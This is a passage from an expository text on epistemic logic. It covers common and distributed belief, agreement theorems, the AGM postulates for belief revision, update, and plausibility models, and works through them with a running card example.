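Ågotnes proved that the complete logic of common belief for n agents has axioms K, D and 4, the principle C_B (C_B φ → φ), and the counting principle for n + 1 formulas. The hard part of the proof was turning a model with a single relation for common belief into one with a separate relation for each agent. Ågotnes splits each world after the initial one into copies, connects the copies with one agent's arrows, and gives each copy one onward arrow that belongs to another agent. The initial world may have too many outgoing arrows to share among n agents, so Ågotnes uses the counting principle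 to reduce them to n. The counting principle is not needed if the models may have any finite number of agents. Some authors count the actual world as reachable in zero steps, which makes every common belief true and gives the logic S4.

### Pooling what a group knows and believes

Common belief contains only what all members share, while distributed belief contains whatever follows from the members' beliefs taken together. Liau's *A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion* uses the standard definition, under which a group has the distributed belief φ at x if φ is true at every world that the belief relations of *all* its members reach from x. If one member rules out a world, the group therefore rules it out too. Distributed knowledge is defined the same way, using the knowledge relations.

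At world b in the card model, Ann's knowledge leaves worlds r, w and b possible, and Bob's leaves only b. Only b is compatible with what both know, so they have distributed knowledge that the card is blue. Pooled knowledge is always consistent because the actual world is compatible with what each agent knows. Pooled beliefs can be inconsistent even when each agent's own beliefs are consistent. At b, Ann's beliefs leave only r possible and Bob's leave only b, so no world is compatible with both. Every formula is true throughout an empty set of worlds, so Ann and Bob have distributed belief in every formula, including contradictions.

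A group's combined beliefs can be inconsistent even when no two members contradict each other. Suppose everyone knows that a card is red, white or blue, and Ann is convinced that it is not red, Bob that it is not white, and Cath that it is not blue. Any two of them can combine their beliefs and arrive at a colour, but the beliefs of all three together rule out every colour.

Liau avoids the breakdown by ranking the agents by reliability and adding their beliefs in that order. When the next agent's beliefs conflict with those already added, one strategy, level cutting, discards the beliefs of that agent and everyone ranked below. The other, level skipping, discards only that agent's beliefs. Suppose Bob ranks first and believes the card is blue, Ann ranks second and believes it is red, and Cath ranks third and believes it is raining. Level cutting keeps only Bob's belief, while level skipping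 keeps Cath's too.

Both strategies discard everything that Ann believes, including beliefs that conflict with nothing. Liau does not try to save some of these beliefs because, in Kripke models, believing p and believing q is the same as believing p ∧ q. If a more reliable agent believes that p and q are not both true, we have to give up p ∧ q as a whole, even though we might want to keep one of p and q.

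Selective repair therefore requires a record of which sentences an agent accepts. In *Graded Distributed Belief*, Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) give each agent such a record, a belief base, with a numerical weight for each sentence. A group also has a base, in which each sentence's weight is the sum of the weights the group's members give it. The group believes φ to degree k if φ still follows no matter which sentences of total weight at most k are removed. Its disagreement has strength at least k if it believes a contradiction to degree k − 1.

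In their example, four committee members have to decide whether a research project is fundable. All agree that it is fundable if and only if the idea is innovative and the consortium is scientifically strong. Ann thinks the idea is innovative, and Cath thinks it is not. Bob thinks the consortium is strong, and John thinks it is not. Suppose Ann's belief has weight 4, Bob's 2, Cath's 3 and John's 1, and the shared criterion has weight 5 for each member.

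- Ann and Bob together believe to degree 1 that the project is fundable. Removing Bob's belief, of weight 2, would be enough to block the conclusion.
- Cath and John together believe to degree 3 that it is not. Either belief is enough for a rejection, so both, with a total weight of 4, would have to go.
- All four together disagree with strength 4. The cheapest way to restore consistency is to remove Cath's belief (3) and John's (1).

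The degrees depend on how the agents have divided their opinions into sentences, which Liau wanted to avoid. But treating equivalent beliefs alike loses the information about which of them support a conclusion independently.

### When do individual beliefs fit together?

Distributed belief reveals an inconsistency in a group, but does not show whether anyone is at fault. Bonanno and Nehring studied when individual beliefs are compatible, using the three conditions behind the collapse described earlier. *Caution* means that agents believe something to be common belief only if they know that it is. *Truth of common belief* means that whatever is common belief is true. *Agreement* means that the group never has a common belief that it lacks common belief in the correctness of everyone's beliefs.

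Ann violates caution in the original card model because she believes, but does not know, that "the card is red" is common belief. At b, this belief is false. In Bonanno and Nehring's example, a philosopher knows that his name is Rabinowicz, while an acquaintance is convinced that it is Rabinowizc and that both of them think so.

| Conditions on the agents | Equivalent condition on the group |
|---|---|
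| Common knowledge of caution | Common knowledge that common belief satisfies axiom 5; equivalently, common knowledge that common beliefs are commonly known to be common beliefs |
| Common knowledge of caution, and agreement | Common belief that nobody has a false belief, and common knowledge that common beliefs are commonly known to be common beliefs |
| Common knowledge of caution and of the truth of common belief | Common knowledge that common belief and common knowledge coincide |
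| All of these together | Common knowledge that nobody has a false belief, so that each agent's beliefs collapse into its knowledge |

Caution does not require people to be right about the world or about each other. We can see this by leaving out white and adding a world r′ in which the card is red but Bob has misread it as blue. Bob cannot tell b from r′, and at both worlds he is convinced that he is at b. At r he knows that the card is red. Ann's knowledge leaves all three worlds open, but her beliefs leave open only r and r′. At b she is still wrongly convinced that the card is red, but she now thinks that Bob may be convinced that it is blue. From each world the belief arrows eventually reach all three, so common belief consists of exactly what is true at all of them. Common knowledge is the same, and both agents satisfy caution.

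However, Ann and Bob violate agreement. At every world, Bob is certain he is not at r′, and Ann thinks that he may be. This is common knowledge, so they can make a bet. Ann pays Bob a large sum if he read the card correctly, and Bob pays Ann a vastly larger one if he did not. Bob is sure he will win, and Ann accepts because the possible prize is so large. Bonanno and Nehring report that, for moderately risk-averse people, agreement holds exactly when such bets cannot yield unlimited expected gains.

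This connection with betting makes agreement the strongest candidate for a requirement of rationality. Common belief that nobody has a false belief is harder to justify as a requirement, even though it would have each agent trust the others' beliefs as it trusts its own. Suppose that the philosopher and his acquaintance both took the wrong spelling for granted until he looked at his birth certificate in private. Because of what he learned, he is now certain that she is mistaken, yet neither has reasoned badly. Caution faces the same objection, because before he looked, he too believed the wrong spelling to be common belief without knowing it. Bonanno and Nehring find caution reasonable only as a constraint on what people believe about each other before they receive private information.

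They regard the truth of common belief as a factual assumption, not a requirement of rationality. In a group of one, common knowledge that common belief is true means that the agent knows all its beliefs are true, so belief becomes equivalent to knowledge. The axioms don't guarantee that a larger group is less likely to be wrong together than its members are separately, though this might seem plausible.

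The condition for common belief to satisfy KD45 can also be stated without referring to knowledge. According to Bonanno and Nehring's *Intersubjective Consistency of Beliefs and the Logic of Common Belief*, common belief satisfies KD45 exactly when the agents are "not too mistaken" about what is common belief. They can still be quite wrong about each other's beliefs in other respects.

### Common belief by degrees

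Agreement concerns beliefs held with full conviction. For degrees of belief, the starting point is a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people begin with the same probabilities (a common prior) and then update them on different private information. If their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, the two probabilities must be equal, so the two people cannot "agree to disagree".

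The theorem requires common knowledge, which is rare. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) starts from a version that requires only common p-belief. An agent *p-believes* an event if the event's probability given the agent's information is at least p. A set of worlds Z is *p-self-evident* if everybody p-believes Z at every world in Z. An event E is *common p-belief* at a world if that world belongs to some p-self-evident set Z and everybody p-believes E at every world in Z. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989), with a refinement by Zvika Neeman (1996), proved that if agents with a common prior have common p-belief of their probabilities for an event, these probabilities differ by at most 1 − p.

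Bob looks at a card drawn from a pack of ten equally likely cards, one of which is blue. The card is not blue, and Ann knows only that Bob has looked. Ann's probability for blue is 0.1, and Bob's is 0. Let Z be the nine worlds where the card is not blue. In each of these worlds, Ann assigns Z a probability of 0.9 and Bob assigns it 1, so Z is 0.9-self-evident. Each agent's probability for blue is constant throughout Z, so these probabilities are common 0.9-belief. The two probabilities differ by 0.1, which is the theorem's upper bound.

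The bound has a short proof. Let Z be the set of worlds where Ann's and Bob's probabilities for E are common p-belief, and let e be the probability of E given Z under the common prior. Ann's probability for E is the same at all the worlds where she p-believes Z, and Z makes up at least a proportion p of the total probability of those worlds. Her probability is lowest if E is false at the ones outside Z, and it is then at least p × e. It is highest if E is true at the ones outside Z, and it is then at most p × e + (1 − p). Bob's probability lies between the same two limits, so the two probabilities differ by at most 1 − p.

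Pacuit and Yang ask how much of probability theory this result needs. They replace probabilities with *plausibility measures*, which assign to an event X, given an event Y, a value from any partially ordered set with a lowest value ⊥ and a highest value ⊤. Some pairs of values may not be comparable. The basic requirements are few:

- Y given Y has the value ⊤, and the impossible event has the value ⊥.
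- An event is never more plausible than one that it entails.
- The plausibility of X given Y is the same as that of "X and Y" given Y.

An agent *d-believes* an event if its plausibility, given the agent's information, is at least d. Common d-belief follows the pattern of common p-belief.

Since the theorem is about differences, the values also need an operation ⊕ that behaves like addition. It must be monotonic, every value must have a complement that brings it up to ⊤, and the plausibility that one of two mutually exclusive events occurs must be the ⊕-sum of their plausibilities. If the plausibility of E lies between a and b given each of several mutually exclusive events, it must also lie between a and b given that one of them occurs. Subtraction, ⊖, then reverses ⊕ wherever a difference exists.

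The main theorem has two further conditions. The first concerns events E₁ and E₂ that are each contained in both A₁ and A₂. If E₁ is at least as plausible given A₁ as given A₂, and its plausibility given A₁ is not ⊥, then the same comparison must hold for E₂. The second is that, for any event and any two agents, the event's plausibility given that one agent believes it to a certain degree must be comparable with its plausibility given that the other does. With a common prior and these conditions, if the agents' plausibilities r_a and r_b for an event are common d-belief at some world, then r_a ⊖ r_b is at most ⊤ ⊖ d, if the difference exists. With ordinary probabilities, this is the 1 − p bound.

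A second version replaces the two further conditions with the multiplication-like operation that the original proof used. Each version covers cases that the other does not. For example, suppose a plausibility is a pair of probabilities, one from each of two measures, and one pair counts as higher than another only if both its numbers are at least as high. Multiplication works here, but the comparison condition fails because pairs such as (1/4, 2/3) and (1/2, 1/2) are not comparable.

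The proviso about differences also matters most in such cases, because the theorem does not limit how far apart two agents' plausibilities can be when the difference between them is undefined. Pacuit and Yang report that their results cover several established models of belief, including those that rank worlds by order alone, and that the theorem typically fails or becomes trivial for models that violate the conditions.

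## What does AGM theory demand of a revised set of beliefs?

The axioms discussed so far describe an agent at a single moment. They allow Ann to be wrong about the card, but they do not determine what she should believe once someone tells her that it is not red. If she simply adds this to her beliefs, she will believe a contradiction, so she has to give up her belief that it is red. She also has to decide what, if anything, to believe in its place.

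Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson gave the theory of belief change its standard form, called AGM after their initials, in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson had previously studied changes in legal codes, while Gärdenfors had worked on the connection between belief change and conditional sentences.

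### Belief sets, expansion and revision

In AGM theory an agent's beliefs form a *belief set*, a set of objective sentences that contains everything that follows from its members. This set is usually called K, but K already stands for knowledge, so we call it S. Then S = Cn(S), where Cn(S) is the set of all logical consequences of S. The agent is therefore logically omniscient, as in a Kripke model.

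In the card example, we can build into the logic that the card has exactly one of the three colours, so no change of belief can remove this. Ann's belief set then contains exactly the sentences true at r, such as red, ¬white and red ∨ blue.

The simplest change is *expansion*. The expansion of S by φ, written S + φ, is Cn(S ∪ {φ}), which contains the old beliefs, φ and everything that follows from them together. If Ann believed only that the card is not white, expansion by ¬red would lead her to believe that it is blue. But she believes that it is red, so S + ¬red contains every sentence. *Revision*, written S ∗ φ, also adds φ but gives up old beliefs where necessary to keep the result consistent. (A third operation, contraction, gives up a belief without adding a new one.)

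Logic alone does not settle which beliefs to give up. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) adapts a textbook example in which someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. She infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, then learns that it is in Brazil. Giving up any one of her three original beliefs would restore consistency.

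Alchourrón and colleagues proposed postulates that they thought every reasonable method of revising beliefs should satisfy. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* identifies two ideas behind them. New information takes precedence over the old beliefs it conflicts with, and the agent keeps as many old beliefs as it can.

### The eight postulates

The names and formulations below follow *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026). The last column applies each postulate to Ann, who believes the card is red and learns that it is not.

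| Postulate | Formula | In words | When Ann learns ¬red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | S ∗ φ = Cn(S ∗ φ) | The agent believes whatever follows from its revised beliefs | She believes white ∨ blue |
| Success | φ ∈ S ∗ φ | The agent believes the new information | She believes ¬red |
| Inclusion | S ∗ φ ⊆ S + φ | The agent adds only what follows from its old beliefs and the new information | No restriction, since S + ¬red contains every sentence |
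| Vacuity | If ¬φ ∉ S, then S ∗ φ = S + φ | If the information is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent simply adds it | Does not apply, since she believed red |
| Consistency | If φ is consistent, so is S ∗ φ | The agent ends up with a contradiction only if the information is one | She gives up red |
| Extensionality | If φ and ψ are equivalent, then S ∗ φ = S ∗ ψ | The wording of the information makes no difference | Learning white ∨ blue would have the same effect |
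| Superexpansion | S ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (S ∗ φ) + ψ | Learning φ and ψ together adds nothing beyond revising by φ and then expanding by ψ | If she learns ¬red ∧ ¬white instead, she believes blue, which (S ∗ ¬red) + ¬white also contains |
| Subexpansion | If ¬ψ ∉ S ∗ φ, then (S ∗ φ) + ψ ⊆ S ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) | If ψ is compatible with the beliefs revised by φ, expanding them by ψ adds nothing beyond learning φ and ψ together | If she still thinks blue possible, expanding by ¬white gives her blue, as learning both would |

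Three results satisfy all eight postulates. Ann may come to believe that the card is white, that it is blue, or only that it is one of the two. The postulates do not guarantee that her new belief is true, so she can replace one false belief with another.

With three colours, the last two postulates exclude nothing that the first six allow, but with more colours they exclude some revisions. Suppose the card could also be green, and that Ann would believe it is white or blue on learning ¬red, but green on learning ¬red ∧ ¬white. This violates Subexpansion, because if she thinks after learning ¬red that blue is possible and green is not, then also ruling out white should lead her to believe that the card is blue.

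Some authors state Vacuity only as S ⊆ S ∗ φ when ¬φ ∉ S. Under this principle, called *preservation*, information compatible with one's beliefs removes none of them. Together with the other postulates, preservation implies the full version of Vacuity. If ψ is in S + φ, then φ → ψ is in S, and by preservation also in S ∗ φ. Since φ is in S ∗ φ by Success, ψ is too by Closure.

### Revision as a move to the most plausible worlds

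In 1988 Adam Grove showed how to picture AGM revision using a system of spheres, which are nested sets of worlds. The innermost sphere contains the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs, and worlds further out are less plausible. To revise by φ, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains a φ-world (a world where φ is true) and takes all the φ-worlds in it. The revised beliefs are the sentences true at all of these worlds.

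A system of spheres amounts to a ranking of the worlds, with ties allowed. Suppose Ann ranks r first, w second and b third. When she learns ¬red, she moves to w, the most plausible world where the card is not red, and believes that the card is white. If she ranked b ahead of w, she would believe that it is blue. If she ranked them equally, she would believe only that it is white or blue. The postulates allow only these three results.

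The match is exact. *A General Katsuno-Mendelzon-Style Characterization of AGM Belief Base Revision* (2021) states it as the principle that the models of the revised beliefs are the most preferred models of the new information. The proof is short when there are finitely many worlds. In it, min(φ) denotes the most plausible φ-worlds.

First, revision by any ranking satisfies the postulates. Closure, Success and Extensionality are immediate, and Consistency holds because some φ-world must be ranked highest. For Inclusion and Vacuity, if φ is compatible with S, the innermost sphere contains some φ-worlds. These make up min(φ), so S ∗ φ is S + φ. If φ is not compatible with S, then S + φ contains every sentence, so Inclusion holds trivially and Vacuity does not apply. The last two postulates hold by the same argument, with min(φ) in place of the innermost sphere. If ψ is true at some worlds in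 min(φ), those worlds make up min(φ ∧ ψ).

For the other direction, suppose a revision operation satisfies all eight postulates. To compare two worlds x and y, we revise by a sentence true only at those two, and count x as at least as plausible as y if the revised beliefs leave x open. By Success and Consistency, the revised beliefs leave open x, y or both, so any two worlds are comparable.

We also have to show that if x is at least as plausible as y, and y as z, then x is at least as plausible as z. Let M be the set of worlds left open after revising by a sentence true only at x, y and z. Superexpansion and Subexpansion together imply that if M contains y or z, then revising by a sentence true only at y and z leaves open exactly those of the two that are in M. The same holds for the other pairs.

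1. If z is in M, so is y, because revising by "y or z" leaves y open.
2. If y is in M, so is x, because revising by "x or y" leaves x open.
3. M is not empty, so x is in M in any case.
4. Revising by "x or z" therefore leaves x open, so x is at least as plausible as z.

The same reasoning shows that S ∗ φ always leaves open exactly the most plausible φ-worlds. If there are infinitely many worlds, the ranking must also give every consistent sentence at least one most plausible world. In *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021) extend this kind of result from propositional logic with finitely many atoms to a very general class of logics.

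### What the postulates leave open

The postulates do not determine the ranking. They even permit an agent to rank every world outside the innermost sphere equally. When such an agent learns something that contradicts its beliefs, it keeps only the new information and its consequences. If Ann revised her beliefs this way and also believed that it was raining, she would stop believing this when she learned that the card is not red. This operation, called full meet revision, satisfies all eight postulates, so they do not ensure that an agent keeps as many of its beliefs as it can.

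Almeida and Casals point out that the theory gives limited guidance on how to obtain the ranking from users, data or experts. It also assumes that the agent can compute all the consequences of a revision, which is infeasible in the worst case for large systems.

The postulates also put little constraint on a second revision, since they concern revisions of one fixed belief set. After learning ¬red, Ann needs a new ranking with w at the top, but the order of the other worlds can change arbitrarily. In the four-colour version, if she originally ranked the worlds red, white, blue, green, she could afterwards rank green ahead of blue, although she has learned nothing that favours green.

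Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997 to prevent this. The postulates apply to an agent's whole epistemic state, which includes the ranking, because two agents with the same beliefs may rank the remaining worlds differently and so revise differently. Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher's Independence postulate (2007) is stronger than the third and fourth postulates. In the table, S stands for the epistemic state, S ∗ φ for the state after learning φ, and "∈" for "is believed in".

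| Postulate | Formula | Condition on the ranking when the agent learns φ |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If ψ entails φ, then (S ∗ φ) ∗ ψ and S ∗ ψ contain the same beliefs | The order among φ-worlds stays the same |
| DP2 | If ψ entails ¬φ, then (S ∗ φ) ∗ ψ and S ∗ ψ contain the same beliefs | The order among ¬φ-worlds stays the same |
| DP3 | If φ ∈ S ∗ ψ, then φ ∈ (S ∗ φ) ∗ ψ | A φ-world ahead of a ¬φ-world stays ahead |
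| DP4 | If ¬φ ∉ S ∗ ψ, then ¬φ ∉ (S ∗ φ) ∗ ψ | A φ-world at least as plausible as a ¬φ-world remains so |
| Independence | If ¬φ ∉ S ∗ ψ, then φ ∈ (S ∗ φ) ∗ ψ | A φ-world at least as plausible as a ¬φ-world ends up ahead |

By DP1, if Ann learns that the card is not red and then that it is blue or green, she should believe what she would have believed on learning only the second fact. She would have believed that the card is blue, so she cannot switch to believing that it is green.

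An example in *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) shows what Independence adds. We believe that an animal is a bird and then see that it is red, but an expert examines it and tells us that it is not a bird. Suppose that we had no opinion about its colour at first, and would still have had none if we had learned only that it was not a bird. Natural revision, the most conservative method, moves only the most plausible red worlds to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking alone. The worlds where the animal is a red non-bird therefore stay level with those where it is a non-bird of another colour, and we stop believing that it is red. DP1 to DP4 allow this, but Independence requires us to keep believing that it is red, because learning that it was not a bird would not have led us to deny it.

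Even these postulates do not require Ann to keep believing what she has learned. Suppose she starts with the ranking r, w, b and learns first that the card is not red, then that it is not white. The second report contradicts the belief she formed after the first, that the card is white. She may accept both reports and conclude that the card is blue. But since she originally thought red more plausible than blue, all the postulates also allow her to doubt the first report and go back to believing that the card is red.

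### When the world has changed

AGM revision assumes that the old beliefs and the new information concern the same situation. The computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued that beliefs should change differently when the world has changed, and they called this second kind of belief change *update*.

Suppose there are two cards on a table and Ann believes that exactly one of them is face up, but has no idea which. She then learns that the left card is face down. If nobody has touched the cards, she should conclude that the right one is face up. This is revision, and Vacuity requires this conclusion because the information is compatible with her beliefs. But suppose she instead learns that somebody has just made sure the left card is face down, turning it over if necessary. Then both cards are now face down if the left one was face up, and otherwise nothing has changed.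 She should therefore have no opinion about the right card and give up her belief that exactly one card is face up.

Update replaces each world the agent thought possible with the closest worlds where the new information is true. Revision selects the most plausible of all the worlds where the information is true. The update postulates share Closure, Success, Consistency, Extensionality and Superexpansion with AGM. In place of Vacuity, they require only that information the agent already believes changes nothing. If the agent's beliefs are inconsistent, revising by consistent information restores consistency, but updating does not, since there is no world to start from.

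### The postulates as modal axioms

The AGM postulates are statements about sets of sentences, not formulas of epistemic logic. Bonanno (2025), in *A modal logic translation of the AGM axioms for belief revision*, connects the two with a conditional, φ > ψ, which means "if φ is (or were) the case, ψ is (or would be) the case". He translates "ψ is in S ∗ φ" as B(φ > ψ), so the agent's present beliefs about conditionals encode how it would revise.

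The models consist of worlds, a serial belief relation, and a *selection function*, which assigns to each world x and non-empty set of worlds E the worlds closest to x given E. The formula φ > ψ is true at x if ψ is true at every world that the function selects for x and the set of φ-worlds. If φ is true at no world, φ > ψ is trivially true. In the card example, if w is the closest world to r where the card is not red, then ¬red > white is true at r. Ann's belief relation leads only to r, so she believes this conditional and would therefore believe white on learning ¬red.

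In the table, □φ means that φ is true at every world of the model, so ¬□¬φ means that φ is possible. The letters φ, ψ and χ stand for objective formulas.

| Postulate | Modal axiom or rule |
|---|---|
| Closure | (B(φ > ψ) ∧ B(φ > (ψ → χ))) → B(φ > χ) |
| Success | B(φ > φ) |
| Inclusion | (¬□¬φ ∧ B(φ > ψ)) → B(φ → ψ) |
| Vacuity | (¬B¬φ ∧ B(φ → ψ)) → B(φ > ψ) |
| Consistency | (¬□¬φ ∧ B(φ > ψ)) → ¬B(φ > ¬ψ); and if ¬φ is a theorem, so is B(φ > ψ) |
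| Extensionality | If φ ↔ ψ is a theorem, so is B(φ > χ) ↔ B(ψ > χ) |
| Superexpansion | (¬□¬(φ ∧ ψ) ∧ B((φ ∧ ψ) > χ)) → B(φ > (ψ → χ)) |
| Subexpansion | (¬B(φ > ¬ψ) ∧ B(φ > (ψ → χ))) → B((φ ∧ ψ) > (ψ ∧ χ)) |

Bonanno showed that each postulate and its modal counterpart correspond to the same property of the models. For Success, the property is that from any world compatible with the agent's beliefs, the function selects only worlds in E. If this property holds, B(φ > φ) is true at every world. If it fails for some E, making an atom p true exactly at the worlds in E makes B(p > p) false at some world.

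Inclusion and Vacuity together imply that an agent that does not believe ¬φ believes φ > ψ exactly when it believes φ → ψ. The two beliefs can differ only when φ would surprise the agent. For example, Ann is convinced that the card is red, so she believes both ¬red → white and ¬red → blue, since both are trivially true at r. But of the corresponding conditionals, she believes only ¬red > white.

The restriction to objective formulas keeps conditionals out of the belief sets. Gärdenfors showed in 1986 that AGM revision becomes trivial if belief sets contain conditionals and an agent accepts "if A, then B" exactly when revising its beliefs by A would lead it to believe B.

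In Bonanno (2026), in *The logic of KM belief update*, the same method yields a modal logic of update, and every axiom of that logic is a theorem of the logic of revision. For example, the update postulate that information one already believes changes nothing becomes Bφ → (Bψ ↔ B(φ > ψ)), which we can prove from the AGM axioms:

1. Suppose Bφ. By axiom D, the agent does not believe ¬φ, so φ is possible.
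2. If Bψ, then B(φ → ψ), and Vacuity gives B(φ > ψ).
3. If B(φ > ψ), then Inclusion gives B(φ → ψ), and together with Bφ this gives Bψ.

Katsuno and Mendelzon also proposed a stronger version of update, in which any two worlds are comparable in closeness to a given world. Its logic differs from that of revision in a single axiom: revision has the axiom for Vacuity, while update has only (Bφ ∧ Bψ) → B(φ > ψ). In the example with two cards, Ann does not already believe that the left card is face down, so the update axiom does not apply. The axiom for Vacuity does apply, so under revision she concludes that the right card is face up. If the information contradicts the agent's beliefs, the two logics impose the same requirements.

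Bonanno concludes that revision is a special case of update and that there is no conceptual difference between them. This is true of the axioms, since any operation that satisfies the AGM postulates also satisfies those for update. But to decide whether Vacuity should apply, Ann still has to know whether somebody has touched the cards, and neither logic has a formula that expresses this.

### Should compatible information ever remove a belief?

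Preservation is the most disputed part of Vacuity. *The Probability of a Possibility* (2013) gives the usual argument for it, that an agent who can accept something without giving up any beliefs should not give up any. *Iteration and Preservation*, a thesis from the University of Oxford, traces this to Gärdenfors's idea of informational economy, that we should not discard information needlessly because it takes effort to acquire. The thesis also quotes Stalnaker, for whom fully accepting something includes being disposed "to continue accepting it unless evidence forces one to give up something".

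Whether preservation holds depends on what we mean by belief. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) lists it alongside weaker principles, such as the principle that learning something you already believe should not make you give up a belief. Both fail for weak belief. In the three-ticket lottery, the ticket-holder weakly believes that ticket 1 will lose and weakly believes that ticket 3 will lose. If she learns that ticket 3 has lost, the probability that ticket 1 will lose falls from 2/3 to 1/2, which is too low for weak belief. Both principles hold for conviction, because if φ has probability 1 and ψ has a probability above 0, φ still has probability 1 given ψ.

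Preservation is harder to defend for conviction when new information undermines the agent's reasons. Suppose Ann is convinced that a card is red only because a friend told her so, and she then learns that he was guessing. The card could still be red, but she should no longer be convinced of it. A defender of preservation can reply that if she was convinced on his word alone, she must also have been convinced that he was not guessing. The new information then contradicts her beliefs, so preservation does not apply. If she had left open that he was guessing, she should not have been convinced that the card was red.

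André Fuhrmann raised another objection in 1989, about agents with beliefs about their own information. Suppose Ann has no opinion about whether it is raining, and so accepts "it is not the case that it must be raining". She then learns that it is raining. This is compatible with her beliefs, so by preservation she keeps her earlier sentence. But she now also accepts "it must be raining", which contradicts it. Some responses were drastic. Isaac Levi excluded such sentences from belief sets, and Krister Segerberg redefined revision so that an agent who learns φ also learns that it believes φ, that it believes that it believes φ, and so on.

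*Iteration and Preservation* argues that none of this is necessary. "Must" refers to the speaker's information, so the sentence expresses one proposition before Ann learns about the rain and another afterwards. She can keep the first proposition without contradiction. We can write Bφ for "Ann now believes φ" and B^ψ φ for "Ann would believe φ on the supposition that ψ". On the supposition that it is raining, she can consistently believe that she did not previously believe it was raining.

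According to the thesis, a different argument against preservation is more convincing. Given a few further assumptions, applying preservation to formulas about the agent's own attitudes implies positive certainty, Bφ → BKφ. One assumption is that agents should not believe "φ, but I do not know φ", even on a supposition. The proof also uses K^ψ φ, which means that the agent would know φ on the supposition that ψ.

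1. Suppose the agent believes φ but does not believe that it knows φ. Let ψ be the formula φ → ¬Kφ.
2. ψ is compatible with its beliefs, since otherwise it would believe φ ∧ Kφ and so believe Kφ.
3. By preservation, it believes φ on the supposition that ψ. By Success, it also believes ψ, and so it believes ¬Kφ.
4. By Inclusion for knowledge, K^ψ φ implies K(ψ → φ). But ψ → φ is equivalent to φ, so an agent that does not know φ does not know it on the supposition that ψ either.
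5. On the supposition that ψ, the agent therefore believes "φ, but I do not know φ on this supposition", which the further assumption forbids.

A similar proof gives positive introspection for belief, Bφ → BBφ. These results do not affect AGM theory in its original form, which covers only objective sentences. But extending preservation to formulas about knowledge, together with the other assumptions, implies positive certainty. With axiom 5 for knowledge, axiom D and the entailment property, belief then collapses into knowledge.

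The thesis doubts both consequences, and therefore preservation. It notes that philosophers have extended Williamson's tree argument from knowledge to belief, where it counts against Bφ → BBφ. It rejects positive certainty because the principle implies that anyone with a belief that falls short of knowledge also has a false belief. In a well-known example, a driver happens to look at the only real barn in an area full of barn façades. He correctly believes that it is a barn, but many philosophers deny that he knows it, although he need not be wrong about anything. If he is fully convinced, however, he would presumably say that he knows it is a barn, and that belief is false. The example is more persuasive for weaker kinds of belief, but the lottery already shows that preservation fails for belief as a probability above one half.

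## How can one model hold both fixed knowledge and revisable belief?

AGM theory has no operator for knowledge. Ann's belief set contains both "the card is red" and "the card is red, white or blue", but nothing in it shows that she knows the disjunction and is merely convinced of the colour. Under the postulates, she could give up either. The cells in Kraus and Lehmann's models separate what Ann knows from what she believes, but they do not determine what she would believe if she turned out to be wrong about the colour.

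Plausibility models combine the two approaches. They keep the cells and add a ranking of the worlds inside each cell, like the one Grove used for AGM revision.

### Cells with a ranking

The definition below follows van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*. A plausibility model has a set of worlds and a valuation, as before. Each agent's indistinguishability relation divides the worlds into cells, and each agent ranks the worlds inside each cell by plausibility. The ranking may contain ties, but any two worlds in a cell must be comparable, and every non-empty set of worlds in a cell must have at least one best member. The truth clauses are:

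- K_a φ is true at x if and only if φ is true at every world in a's cell at x.
- B_a φ is true at x if and only if φ is true at the best worlds in that cell.
- B_a^ψ φ is true at x if and only if φ is true at the best ψ-worlds in that cell.

The third clause defines conditional belief, and plain belief is the special case where ψ is a tautology. The cells are strictly redundant, because two worlds are in the same cell exactly when the agent's ranking compares them.

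In the card example, Ann's only cell contains r, w and b. Suppose she ranks r first, w second and b third.

| Formula | Worlds to check | True? |
|---|---|---|
| K_Ann (red ∨ white ∨ blue) | r, w, b | Yes |
| K_Ann red | r, w, b | No |
| B_Ann red | r | Yes |
| B_Ann^¬red white | w | Yes |
| B_Ann^¬red blue | w | No |
| B_Ann^(¬red ∧ ¬white) blue | b | Yes |
| B_Ann^¬red K_Bob white | w | Yes |

The last row shows why the model is useful for several agents. If Ann supposes that the card is not red, she changes her mind about Bob as well as about the card. Bob knows at b that she would do this, because she has the same ranking at every world. So he knows both that the card is not white and that Ann would conclude it is white if she supposed, correctly, that it is not red.

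A conditional belief differs from a belief in φ → ψ, just as belief in Bonanno's φ > ψ does. *Conditional Beliefs*, by Girlando, Negri and colleagues, adapts an example of Stalnaker's in which an agent is convinced that Jones is a coward but would stop believing this on learning that Jones had been sent into battle, since only brave men are sent. We can consistently express this as B coward and ¬B^battle coward. We cannot replace the second formula with ¬B(battle → coward), because B(battle → coward) follows from B coward.

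Conditional belief also cannot be defined from knowledge and plain belief together. If we swap w and b in Ann's ranking, the cells and the best world stay the same, so every formula built from K and B keeps its truth value, but B_Ann^¬red white becomes false.

### How knowledge limits revision

Three principles link knowledge to conditional belief:

- Kφ → B^ψ φ: an agent goes on believing what it knows, whatever it supposes.
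- ¬K¬ψ → ¬B^ψ ⊥: a supposition compatible with the agent's knowledge never leads it to inconsistent beliefs.
- B^ψ φ → KB^ψ φ: an agent knows its own conditional beliefs.

The best ψ-worlds all lie in the agent's cell, so anything true throughout the cell is true at them. This gives Kφ → B^ψ φ, and the entailment property is the case where ψ is a tautology. If the agent does not know ¬ψ, the cell contains a ψ-world and therefore a best one. No contradiction can be true there, so the agent's beliefs given ψ are consistent. The agent knows its conditional beliefs because its ranking is the same throughout the cell.

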